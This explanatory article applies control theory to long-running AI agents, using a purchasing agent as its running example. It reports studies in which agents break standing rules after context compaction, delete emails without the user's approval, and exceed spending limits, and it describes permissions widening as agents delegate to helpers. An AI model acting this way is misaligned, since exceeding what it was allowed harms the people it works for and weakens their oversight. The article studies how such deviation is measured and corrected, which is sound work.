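# Bounded-deviation targets for long-running AI agents

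## How a long-running agent deviates and is corrected

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as sending an email, editing a file or placing an order. Alignment means making such a system behave as the people responsible for it intend. For a short task, they can state the target as a list of things to get right. An agent that runs for months makes thousands of decisions, some of them wrong, while people and other programs keep catching and undoing its mistakes. A bounded-deviation target allows for these mistakes by specifying how far the agent's behaviour may be from the intended behaviour, and how soon it must return within that distance after something pushes it outside.

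The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a system near a desired state by measuring its error and feeding back a correction. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argued that alignment research should use more of it. Much alignment work reports observations about particular AI models, and those observations are hard to generalise, while control theory models noise and uncertainty explicitly.

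### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The surrounding program puts the user's request and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

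The model's context is the text it receives at each step. Apart from its training, this is the only information the model has, and its length is limited. As a long run approaches the limit, the program compacts the conversation by replacing older material with a summary. Anthropic's agent software does the same, and the company warns developers that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

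Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use control theory to describe this setup. They treat the model as a policy that picks actions probabilistically and the harness as the controller, because it determines what the model sees and which feedback it receives.

Suppose a company puts such an agent in charge of purchasing for a year. The instruction sets an annual budget, limits the agent to approved suppliers, and requires it to pass any large order to a person. This is close to current practice. Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that Amazon now lets companies give agents a budget for certain products and set rules for which purchases need a person's approval. Year-long runs so far exist mainly in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench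 2* page describes a test by the safety startup Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and has to cope with delays and with suppliers who act against its interests.

An episode is one continuous run of an agent, from its instruction to its end, so the purchasing agent's whole year is one episode. The agent's deviation at a given step is a non-negative number that measures how far its behaviour is from the intended behaviour. For the purchasing agent, a step is a week, and the deviation is the share of its open orders that break the budget or the supplier policy. The deviation is 0 when every open order complies and 0.1 when a tenth of them do not.

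Researchers have also measured deviation in quite different ways. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that a model gives to each next piece of text with those of a reference policy, a stand-in for good behaviour. The reference was GPT-4.1 with the user's original goal in its context. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a score between 0 and 1. By default, 60% of the score reflects how far the agent falls short of its rules, which can include spending limits, and 40% reflects how much its recent mix of actions differs from the mix in a well-behaved session. Both papers also use "drift" for the level of deviation. Keeping "drift" for the change in deviation over an episode is clearer, because an agent can have a large deviation that stays constant.

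### Disturbance and correction

A disturbance is anything that pushes the agent away from the intended behaviour. Some disturbances are random. The model samples its output at random, so the same context can lead to a good order one time and a bad one another time. Others come from outside, as when a supplier's email falsely announces that the approved list has changed, or a department head wants laptops by tomorrow from a shop that is not on the list. Delegation can also cause them. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a narrow permission can widen as one agent hands work to another, so that permission to inspect a system becomes permission to change it. For example, if a purchasing agent asks a helper to compare prices, the helper might place an order.

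Lost memory is easier to isolate in an experiment. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents built on seven models a standing rule, then a long stretch of routine work, and finally a request that the rule forbade. No agent broke the rule while it was still in the context. After a compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs, and the violation rate for a rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 percentage points. Every run ended in a forbidden request, so these figures measure how often agents break the rule once such a request arrives, and would overstate the share of orders that go wrong in an ordinary week. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, saw the same effect with an agent told to suggest emails for deletion and wait for the user's approval. It deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards.

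The evidence from real coding sessions is weaker. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents broke 7 of 24 rules that a summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of 137 that it had kept (19%), counting only rules that came up again. In so small a sample, that gap could easily be due to chance. The 19% matters as much as the gap, because agents also break rules that are still in their context, and perfect memory would therefore leave a good deal of disturbance.

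Correction works through the same loop. A reminder puts the rule back into the context. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Chen had the harness re-insert the rule after every compaction, and violations returned to 0%. Anthropic recommends keeping lasting rules in a file that its software adds to every request. Tests can also correct the agent. For example, a short script can compare each order with the supplier list and send back the ones that fail. Human review is slower but catches things that nobody thought to write a test for.

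The correcting signal should come from outside the agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that revised their own reasoning without external feedback did not reliably improve it, and sometimes made it worse. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* guide recommends a second agent for code review because a reviewer with fresh context is less biased by the main agent's reasoning.

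The time a correction takes also matters. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports on Luna, an agent that runs a real shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna responded with warnings and extra training. Eventually the lab told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reassess the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Zhang and colleagues define control lag as the number of steps between when an anomaly is detected and when a correction reaches the model. This measure excludes the time before the fault is detected, which could be most of the delay in a case like Luna's.

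### The simplest model

Write Dₜ for the deviation at step t. Between one step and the next, correction removes some of the existing deviation and disturbance adds some more. Let the correction rate γ be the share of the current deviation that correction removes in one step, a number between 0 and 1, and let ν be the new error per step. Then

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ) Dₜ + ν.

For the purchasing agent, γ = 0.2 means each week's checks find and cancel a fifth of the bad orders, and ν = 0.02 means new bad orders add two percentage points to the share.

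The deviation stops changing when correction removes exactly as much as disturbance adds, which is when γD = ν. The level at which this happens is the residual level:

L = ν/γ.

With the numbers above, L = 0.02/0.2 = 0.10. To see that the deviation really goes there, subtract L from both sides of the recursion and replace ν by γL. This gives Dₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − γ)(Dₜ − L), so the distance to the residual level shrinks by the same factor at every step. After t steps,

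Dₜ = L + (1 − γ)ᵗ (D₀ − L).

If the deviation starts at 0.5, after ten weeks it is 0.10 + 0.8¹⁰ × 0.40, or about 0.143. The table shows the agent's deviation over the year from two starting points, and then with either correction or new error switched off.

| Week | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0 | No correction (γ = 0), start at 0 | No new error (ν = 0), start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
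| 1 | 0.420 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.089 | 0.20 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| 52 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.04 | 0.000 |

An agent that starts the year with no bad orders gets worse until its share of bad orders reaches 0.10, the same level that an agent reaches if it starts with half its orders wrong. Someone who watched only the first agent's first ten weeks would see it steadily deteriorate and might expect that to continue.

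Without correction, the model becomes Dₜ = D₀ + νt, which grows without limit. A share of orders cannot exceed 1, so the formula no longer applies by the last row, where it gives 1.04. With steady correction, the deviation tends to zero only if there is no new error, in which case it halves about every three weeks. If ν is above zero, a deviation of ν remains even when γ = 1, which clears every old mistake at each step.

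A tolerance band is the range of deviation that a specification accepts. If the company accepts anything up to 0.15, the agent that starts at 0.5 enters the band in week ten and stays there. Control theory calls such systems ultimately bounded, though its definition is stricter than this example needs. If the company insists on 0.05, waiting will not help, and it has to change ν or γ. Halving the new error or doubling the correction rate lowers the residual level to 0.05, and doubling the correction rate also makes the agent settle faster. Some software already has a small tolerance band. Anthropic's agent software compares spending on the model with the user's cap only after each response arrives, so the total can exceed the cap by the cost of that response, plus whatever helper agents spend before they stop. Anthropic tells developers to leave headroom for this.

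The two parameters roughly match a distinction that Zhang and colleagues draw. They argue that a more capable model lowers the rate at which anomalies arise, while the harness determines the response to an anomaly. In the recursion, this would mean that better models reduce ν and better harnesses raise γ. But the strength of a correction also depends on the model. In the inbox experiment, the harness delivered the reminder every time, and the model still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

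There is some evidence that real deviations behave like this. Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in deviation from one turn to the next as a + bD, which is the same recursion with ν = a and γ = −b, and its resting level is −a/b. When they added reminders of the goal, the fitted level for LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6 on their scale. As the formula would suggest, reminders lowered the level but did not eliminate it. But these conversations lasted about ten turns, far fewer than a purchasing agent would take in a year. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a continuous-time version, whose resting level, α/γ, has the same form.

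The assumption that ν stays constant is the most likely to fail. Agents reuse their own records, and a bad order from March can serve as the precedent for another in June. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent whose error rate rises with the share p of wrong entries in its trusted memory, as e₀ + κp, up to a maximum of 1. If the purchasing agent's new error grows with its deviation in the same way, as ν + κD, the recursion becomes Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ + κ)Dₜ + ν and the residual level becomes ν/(γ − κ). With κ = 0.1, the level doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. At κ = 0.2, the feedback cancels the correction and the deviation rises at a constant rate. Above that, the rise accelerates. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a similar acceleration: a stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions early in the run and by 0.19 points later. Those figures come from a simulation,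 so they illustrate self-reinforcing errors but are not evidence that deployed agents have them.

The value of ν also varies from week to week. If it varies at random around 0.02, the average deviation still settles at 0.10, but the deviation in any single week can be well above that.

A company that wants to hold its purchasing agent to such a target must therefore decide how to state the band, including how soon the agent must be inside it and how often it may leave. The company also needs a way to measure deviation from records of what the agent did, since it isn't given γ and ν. Finally, it must decide when being inside the band is good enough. If a tenth of the orders are out of policy, they could all be printer paper from the wrong shop, or they could include one large payment to a fraudster that no later correction can recover.

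## Ultimate boundedness and related notions from control theory

In the recursion, the purchasing agent ends up near a deviation of 0.10 wherever it starts. Control theory has several guarantees for systems that behave like this, but some are weaker than they sound. For example, a company could have a valid proof that its agent will end up inside the tolerance band, and the agent could still leave the band in week three.

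### Stability and ultimate boundedness

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with any outside influences, determines what the system will do next. Here x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, and |x| is its distance from the desired state, x = 0. A state is an equilibrium if a system that starts there stays there.

Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, describes the definition of stability as a challenge and an answer. The challenger names a distance ε, however small, and the engineer must answer with a distance δ such that every run starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The equilibrium is stable if the engineer can find such a δ for every ε. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every run that starts close enough converges to it. Convergence alone does not guarantee stability, because in some systems every nearby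 run converges but may first move far from the equilibrium, however close it started.

An agent that makes new mistakes every week fails both definitions. In the recursion, an agent that starts with no bad orders climbs to 0.10, so the challenge ε = 0.05 has no answer. Ultimate boundedness replaces "as close as anyone likes" with one fixed distance b. The lecture slides *Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* define it as follows. The solutions of a system are uniformly ultimately bounded, with ultimate bound b, if there is a number c > 0 such that for every a between 0 and c there is a time T ≥ 0 with

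|x(t₀)| ≤ a ⇒ |x(t)| ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T.

The guarantee covers only runs that start within a radius c. The number a limits how far out a particular run starts, and T may depend on it. To get within a band of 0.15, the purchasing agent needs 4 weeks from a starting deviation of 0.2, 10 weeks from 0.5, and 13 weeks if every order is bad at the start. If a can be arbitrarily large, the system is globally ultimately bounded.

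T may also depend on b. Starting from a deviation of 0.5, the agent needs 17 weeks to get below 0.11. For b = 0.10 there is no finite T, because the deviation approaches the residual level without reaching it. The band therefore has to be wider than the residual level.

"Uniformly" means that neither c nor T depends on the starting time t₀. If the agent can recover from a deviation of 0.5 within ten weeks starting in January, it must also be able to do so starting in October. An agent whose memory fills up with old material could fail this condition even if its corrections worked well at first.

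The definition places no limit on the deviation before t₀ + T. The slides cover that period with a separate property, uniform boundedness, which requires every run that starts within distance a to stay within some larger distance at all times. A company that cares about overshoot in the first weeks has to ask for both properties.

### The Lyapunov argument

Engineers can often prove ultimate boundedness without solving the system's equations. They look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and check whether V falls as the system runs. Under a lasting disturbance V cannot fall everywhere, but it is enough for V to fall whenever the state is outside some ball of radius μ around the desired state.

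Suppose the region between an inner level p and an outer level q of V lies outside the ball, and V falls at a rate of at least k throughout it. A run that starts at time t₀ with V at or below q then satisfies V ≤ q − k(t − t₀) while it remains between the levels, so it reaches the inner level within time (q − p)/k. V then stays at or below p, because it is falling at that boundary.

For the purchasing agent, V can be the deviation D itself. Its weekly change is 0.02 − 0.2D, which is −0.01 at D = 0.15 and more negative above that. An agent that starts at 0.5 must therefore be inside the band after at most 0.35/0.01 = 35 weeks. It actually takes ten weeks, and the bound is higher because it assumes the slowest rate of decrease throughout. With weekly steps, the argument also requires that no single step can take the agent out of the band. This holds here because a deviation of 0.15 or less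 is followed by one of 0.14 or less.

When the state has more than one number, the set in which the run ends up is usually larger than the ball. Suppose the company tracks overspending, x₁, and off-list orders, x₂, and uses V = x₁² + 4x₂². The smallest level set that contains the ball is V ≤ 4μ², which extends to x₁ = 2μ. A system with x₂ just below μ could move to x₁ just below 2μ while V falls slightly the whole way. In general, if V lies between m|x|² and M|x|², the ultimate bound is μ√(M/m), which is 2μ here.

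*Nonlinear Control Lecture # 10 Time Varying and Perturbed Systems* analyzes a damped spring whose pull weakens as it stretches, under a disturbance of at most d. The Lyapunov function V decreases whenever the state is more than 3.24d from the origin, and the ultimate bound is 5.98d. The proof works only for d below 0.2278, but under a constant push the spring has a resting position for any d up to 2/3. This comparison is imperfect because a varying push can move the spring further than a constant one of the same size. Still, the proof probably excludes some disturbances that the spring could withstand.

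A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of instability. Schuster shows this with a pendulum with friction. If V is the pendulum's mechanical energy, the basic theorem proves only that the resting position is stable, but a slightly different V proves that the pendulum also comes to rest there.

### Invariance, practical stability and input-to-state stability

A set is forward invariant if no run that starts inside it ever leaves. Skjetne (2004) uses this property to build more general results in *Set-stability for nonlinear systems*. The purchasing agent's band from 0 to 0.15 is forward invariant. Invariance alone guarantees nothing about runs that start outside the set. Ultimate boundedness covers those runs, but it permits a run that starts inside the band to leave and come back before T.

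Engineers often enforce invariance with a safety filter, which changes a command as little as possible while keeping the state in a safe set. A payment system that refuses any order above the remaining budget is a simple example. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey such filters for systems that contain language models.

"Practical stability" has more than one meaning. In an older usage, the engineer fixes two distances in advance, and a run that starts within the smaller one must stay within the larger one. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (Bingöl, 2026) describes a related property, short-time stability, that applies only over a fixed window of time. It doesn't require convergence, and V may grow if it grows slowly enough. For example, a purchasing agent that starts at zero and adds 0.002 of error a week, with no correction, reaches 0.104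 after 52 weeks, which is inside a band of 0.15. If the episode ends there, the company may not care that the deviation would have kept growing.

More recent papers call a result "practical" when the system gets close to its target but does not reach it, which is nearly the same as ultimate boundedness. Bingöl audited published control designs and found that estimation and approximation errors had often weakened an exact guarantee to a practical one.

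Input-to-state stability describes how the bound depends on the disturbance. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, writes it as a limit with two parts. With g for the second part, so that γ can keep its meaning as the correction rate, it is

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + g(largest disturbance so far).

The first part depends on the initial deviation and fades to zero. The second part remains, and it is zero when the disturbance is zero. For the purchasing agent, the inequality becomes Dₜ ≤ (1 − γ)ᵗD₀ + ν_max/γ, where ν_max is the largest new error in any week. With γ = 0.2, the second part is five times ν_max. A proof of ultimate boundedness may give b for only one level of disturbance, while input-to-state stability gives a b for every level. Input-to-state stability also implies that the deviation fades to zero if the disturbance does.

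A system that recovers perfectly without disturbance may still lack this property. Dashkovskiy (2025) notes in *Introduction to input-to-state stability* that this cannot happen in linear systems but can in nonlinear ones. Sontag gives the example x′ = −arctan x + u. The state returns to zero from any start when u = 0, but a constant u = 2 drives it up without limit because arctan x never exceeds about 1.57. Human review of orders could fail in the same way. If reviewers can cancel at most three bad orders a week, they can keep up with a steady two, but a steady four creates a backlog that grows without limit.

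Input-to-state stability is also useful for analyzing delegation. Sontag shows that a chain of input-to-state stable systems is itself input-to-state stable, so if each agent in a chain limits the effect of errors in what it receives, the whole chain does too. If the last system's output feeds back into the first, the amplification around the loop must also be small enough. The precedent effect in the previous section is such a loop, and its amplification, κ/γ, must be below 1.

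The target itself can be a band. Skjetne measures the distance from a state to a set, which is zero when the state is inside the set. With a band of 0.15, a deviation of 0.23 counts as an excess of 0.08, and the same theorems apply to the excess.

### Choosing the band and the settling time in advance

The definition of ultimate boundedness allows b and T to be whatever the analysis produces, but a company would rather choose them first. *Control design with guaranteed ultimate bound for feedback linearizable systems* (Kofman, Fontenla and colleagues, 2008) gives a procedure that lets the designer choose b. Its example is an electrical generator with three state variables and a disturbance of at most 0.001. The chosen ultimate bounds on the three variables are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, and the procedure computes a feedback rule that guarantees them. The guarantee requires a model of the generator,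 a known limit on the disturbance and a start inside a stated region. The disturbance must also enter the system at the same place as the control. Someone who runs a purchasing agent has, at best, rough estimates of these things.

Prescribed performance adds the settling time. The engineer draws an envelope that narrows over time, and the error has to stay inside it from the first moment. In weekly steps, a common form is

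ρₜ = ρ_∞ + (ρ₀ − ρ_∞)rᵗ,

where ρ₀ is the starting width, ρ_∞ the final width and r sets how fast the envelope narrows. With ρ₀ = 0.60, ρ_∞ = 0.12 and r = 0.8, the envelope falls below 0.15 in week 13. The purchasing agent that starts at 0.5 stays inside it all year. With a final width of 0.08, which is below the residual level, the same agent would break the envelope in week nine. Drawing an envelope does not make a system follow it. Controllers built for this purpose push harder as the error nears the edge, and for the purchasing agent that might mean reviewing a larger share of orders as the deviation rises.

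Bingöl classifies settling-time guarantees by how much they depend on the starting state. The settling time may grow with the initial error, have one upper limit for all starting states, or meet a deadline the designer chooses in advance. The review shows that limits on control strength and gaps between measurements can delay a chosen deadline or remove it altogether. Both problems apply to an agent that people review once a week.

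### When the bound disappears

The recursion with constant γ and ν is linear, and this makes it too reassuring. A small nonlinear example behaves quite differently:

x′ = −x + x³ + d.

Here x is the deviation, −x is the correction, x³ is new error that existing error produces, and d is a constant disturbance. At x = 0.1 the cubic term is 0.001, so the correction dominates. At x = 1 the two cancel. Without disturbance, the deviation returns to zero in every run that starts below 1 and grows without limit in every run that starts above 1. The set of starting points from which a system returns is its region of attraction.

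With a disturbance d, the system can rest only where x − x³ = d. For d = 0.2, the two such points above zero are 0.209 and 0.879. The deviation falls between these points and rises outside them, so the system settles near 0.21 if it starts below about 0.88 and escapes if it starts above that. Any b slightly above 0.21 is an ultimate bound, but only for starts below 0.88. The Lyapunov function V = x² shows that the same bound holds if the disturbance varies but never exceeds 0.2 in size.

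| Disturbance d | Level at which x settles | Starts above this escape | Recovery rate near the settled level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.946 | 0.97 |
| 0.20 | 0.209 | 0.879 | 0.87 |
| 0.30 | 0.339 | 0.786 | 0.66 |
| 0.38 | 0.523 | 0.630 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | none | every start escapes | none |

The largest value of x − x³ is 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x ≈ 0.577. If the disturbance d exceeds this, x′ is positive for every deviation and no band exists. There is therefore no settled level at d = 0.4, although someone who had measured the level at d = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would probably expect about 0.5.

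This would also be easy to miss in a short record. At d = 0.4, a run that starts at zero slows down as it passes 0.577 and takes about ten units of time to get from 0.48 to 0.68. At d = 0.2, a run from zero gets nine tenths of the way to its settled level in less than three units. An observer watching the slow stretch could badly misjudge the system by concluding that it had settled at around 0.6. The last column of the table might give some warning, because recovery from small disturbances slows down well before the band vanishes.

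A bound is therefore local, meaning that it holds for a range of starting points and a range of disturbances, and near the edge of either range a small change can remove it. At d = 0.38, the settled level is only about 0.11 below the point of escape, so a single week with an unusually large disturbance could push the system past that point. Random noise with no upper limit would eventually produce such a week.

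Whether agents have such thresholds is an open question, but the precedent effect is a reason to expect them. The earlier model kept κ constant, so the deviation was bounded either from every starting point or from none. If bad precedents become more influential as they accumulate, κ rises with the deviation, so the agent could recover from a few bad orders but not from many.

Local guarantees also appear in work on language models. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a control method that keeps generated text within a safety margin. Its starting condition depends only on the prompt, so the operator can check it before the model writes anything. But the required correction grows without limit in states where the control has almost no influence on the margin. The guarantee excludes those states, and its key assumption must be checked again for each trained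 model.

### Language models in a control loop

Du and Chan describe a direct way to apply input-to-state stability to language models. The model sits above a conventional controller and changes its settings every few seconds or minutes. They treat each setting as the ideal value plus an error. If the conventional loop is input-to-state stable and the model's error is bounded, the combined system has an ultimate bound that grows with the error and with the time between calls to the model. They call this "a design template, not a theorem" because each real system has to meet the conditions in its own way.

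For the company, this would mean that ordinary software places the orders by a fixed rule and the model only adjusts quantities once a week. An agent that chooses and places the orders itself belongs to the survey's category with the weakest guarantees, which are based mostly on tests.

The limit on the model's error is the weakest part of the template. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and they allow for heavy tails, where very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. The bound in input-to-state stability depends on the largest disturbance so far, so even rare large errors matter over a long run. If the error has a 1% chance of exceeding some limit each week, independently of other weeks, it has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The survey also notes that such proofs usually assume a small change in the input causes only a limited change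 in the output, which does not hold for language models. For example, a slight rewording of a supplier's email could lead the agent to place an order it would otherwise have refused.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, put more of the agent inside the model. Their state includes the physical system, the agent's memory, its adjustable parameters, the strategy it is using, the arrangement of its tools and its current goal. Their main theorem gives a condition that they call a stability budget. In simplified notation it is

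λ > A + G + R + (ln J₁)/τ₁ + (ln J₂)/τ₂.

Here λ is the rate at which the Lyapunov function would fall if the agent changed nothing about its own setup. A, G and R measure how much adapting parameters, revising goals and acting with a delay slow that fall. Each change of strategy may multiply the Lyapunov function by up to J₁, and such changes are on average at least τ₁ apart. J₂ and τ₂ are the corresponding bounds for rearranging the tools.

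Suppose λ is 0.2 per week and a change of strategy can raise the function by half. If nothing else reduces λ, the changes must be at least ln 1.5/0.2, or about two weeks, apart. If other effects halve λ, the minimum gap is about four weeks. So an agent that switches strategy every few days could make the whole system unstable, even if each switch is sensible.

In a simulation of a system with two state variables, the theory predicted that switches had to be at least 1.30 seconds apart, and the simulated system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds. The agreement is good, but all of the simulations use small systems without a language model. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for decisions that involve large language models. They also set ambiguity in language to zero, which excludes misleading emails and conflicting requests from the analysis. Under their theorem,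 the state converges to zero, so the theorem would need an extra term for new mistakes before it could describe a tolerance band.

### Stable parts do not guarantee a stable agent

An agent that copies a stable expert can be unstable even in a stable environment, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They study imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recordings of an expert and gets no further contact with the expert or the environment. The environment is exponentially stable, both on its own and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Even so, in some tasks a smooth, deterministic imitator's error when it acts is larger than its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number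 of steps.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell which environment is real. Doing nothing would keep either environment stable, because both settle by themselves, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any policy that imitates the expert well enough destabilises one of the environments, where small errors then grow exponentially.

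In a simulation of a hard case, a standard imitator's error grew in this way. Taking random actions or no action gave larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy.

The theorem covers continuous actions, such as the force of a robot arm, but a language model produces discrete tokens. For discrete actions, earlier theory limits the growth of error to a polynomial in the number of steps, and in some cases error doesn't grow at all. For robots, Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time reduced the problem, as did using diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid it. The theorem also doesn't cover a purchasing agent that gets regular corrections while it works.

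The result undermines the assumption in Du and Chan's template that the model's error is a disturbance with a fixed limit, though it doesn't prove that language-model agents diverge. An imitator's error may be small in situations the expert visited and much larger elsewhere. When the error depends on the agent's state, it becomes part of the feedback loop, and a limit measured during good behaviour may not hold after the first few mistakes.

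### The missing state, distance and Lyapunov function

To prove any of these guarantees for a deployed agent, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as its state. Zhang and colleagues use the full context window plus any persistent memory, while Eslami and Yu use a longer list that includes goals and tools. Zhang and colleagues call an agent stable if its expected progress toward the goal never decreases, which is not the control-theory definition. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, covers work that applies stability to a model's hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes and generates text.

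Some of the relevant state may be outside all of these. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes how a tool that one agent registers can still be in place, with that agent's preferences, when a second agent calls a tool by the same name. The second agent then gets dates in the wrong format, and the standard log shows only a successful call.

The deviation cannot serve as the state, because agents with the same deviation can behave differently later. Two purchasing agents may both have a deviation of zero even though one has the supplier rule in its context and the other lost it in a compaction. They will behave alike until a request arrives that the rule forbids. A recursion in D alone treats them as identical. The missing condition is what control engineers call detectability, which roughly means that a system's outputs cannot look normal indefinitely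 while its internal state is far from where it should be.

There is also no agreed way to measure distance. Sontag works from the principle that notions of stability should survive a change of variables, even a nonlinear one. If the company measured deviation by the square of the share of bad orders, its agent would still be ultimately bounded, but the residual level would be 0.01 instead of 0.10. A change of scale like this alters the number in the contract but not whether a bound exists, so bounds of 0.1 from two different papers may not be comparable.

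The Lyapunov function is the hardest to supply. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes constructing one as "hard work, demanding skill and experience", even for systems whose equations engineers can write down. There are two candidates for language models. One, from *ControlJEPA* (2026), measures how far a model's hidden states deviate sideways from a straight reference line. The model is trained to satisfy V_{t+1} ≤ rV_t + s, with r below 1, which is the previous section's recursion written as an inequality. If the inequality holds, the long-run bound on V is s/(1 − r). But the training only penalises violations, so the inequality may still fail in use, and a hidden state close to the line may not correspond to an order that the company would approve.

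*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) models an agent as moving at random between a set of standard states, and uses its movements to estimate a potential that ranks those states. This potential looks more like an energy for the agent as a whole. However, the ranking reflects where the agent tends to go, while a Lyapunov function of deviation would need to have its lowest point where the company wants the agent to go.

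Sontag reports a theorem that every input-to-state stable system has a suitable Lyapunov function. An agent's loop therefore has one if it is input-to-state stable and fits the smooth equations the theorem assumes. But the theorem gives no practical way to find the function when nobody can write down the system's equations.

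## The argument for a tolerance band instead of an exact target

The argument for accepting some deviation within a tolerance band rests on three premises: lasting disturbance makes zero deviation impossible, forcing the deviation towards zero takes a lot of resources, and an agent told to make certain of an exact result never has a reason to stop working. Each premise holds in some situations but fails for some of the rules a company would give a purchasing agent.

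### Zero error under lasting disturbance

In the recursion, the deviation settles at ν/γ, which is zero only when there is no new error. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) proves a similar result about teams of agents that rewrite their own memory. One agent divides a task among the others, and the team writes lessons from its work, some of them wrong, into shared notes that it reads later. The underlying language models stay fixed, so the notes are the main way the team can improve.

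Let V be the team's error, the gap between its expected performance and the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the team keeps every lesson it writes, and its next error averages at most (1 − γ)V + ν. Then the expected error never exceeds the deviation given by the recursion if both start at the same level. In the long run, the expected error is at most ν/γ, which is 0.10 with the purchasing agent's numbers.

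This is only an upper bound. A team whose lessons all happened to be right would also satisfy it, and its error could fall to zero. To prove that some error remains, Chen and colleagues add a condition they call persistent harmful commitment. In every state the team can reach, the expected next error must also be at least (1 − γ′)V + ν′, with ν′ above zero. The long-run error is then at least ν′/γ′. For example, γ′ = 0.25 and ν′ = 0.01 give a lower bound of 0.04, so the long-run error would lie between 0.04 and 0.10. They suggest testing the condition by regressing each step's error on the one before. Disturbance alone does not rule out zero error, so an agent's records are needed to check whether it is out of reach.

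A team can add a gate, a check that every lesson must pass before it enters the notes. Chen and colleagues prove that a gate that reads only the team's text cannot reduce the error in every environment, however capable the model behind it. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a note that a supplier's prices include delivery. At one company this is true, and relying on it cuts the error from 0.2 to 0.1. At another it is false, and relying on it raises the error from 0.2 to 0.6. If the text is the same at both companies, the gate must either accept the note at both or reject it at both. Rejecting it leaves both errors at 0.2, and accepting it raises their average to 0.35. The theorem covers any sequence of such notes, including ones that help only the second company. If both errors start at the same level, no higher than one half, at least one of them ends no lower than it began.

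The theorem concerns the worse of the two environments, so a text-only judge may still help on average. It also doesn't apply when the text alone settles the matter, as with a complete mathematical proof.

A gate that can check a note against the environment, for instance by comparing it with an invoice, avoids the problem. In the same two environments, a gate that measures the real error accepts only the helpful notes, and the error goes to zero in both. If a fifth of updates include a note that halves the error, the expected error falls by 10% per update, from 0.2 to below 0.001 after 52 updates.

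The general version of this result covers any gate that accepts only changes that strictly lower the error on a fixed test. The test error then converges to zero if helpful changes keep appearing and each removes, on average, at least a fixed share of the remaining error. If helpful changes become rarer as the error shrinks, convergence can be very slow. The result applies to the real task only if zero error on the test guarantees zero error on the task.

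In the recursion, a gate lowers ν, while a reminder or a review raises γ. Correcting mistakes after they happen always leaves the latest ones in place for a while, but a perfect check beforehand would let none through.

The gates in the experiments were imperfect. In games with an exact measure of progress, the team's final error was 0.42 when it kept every lesson, 0.28 with a text-only gate and 0.14 with a gate that consulted the game. The gate that consulted the game still accepted 6.2% of harmful lessons, because its test did not fully agree with an independent measure of the error. On 500 software-repair tasks, a team with a gate that ran the project's tests solved 72.2%, compared with 58.4% for a team with the same model and budget but no gate.

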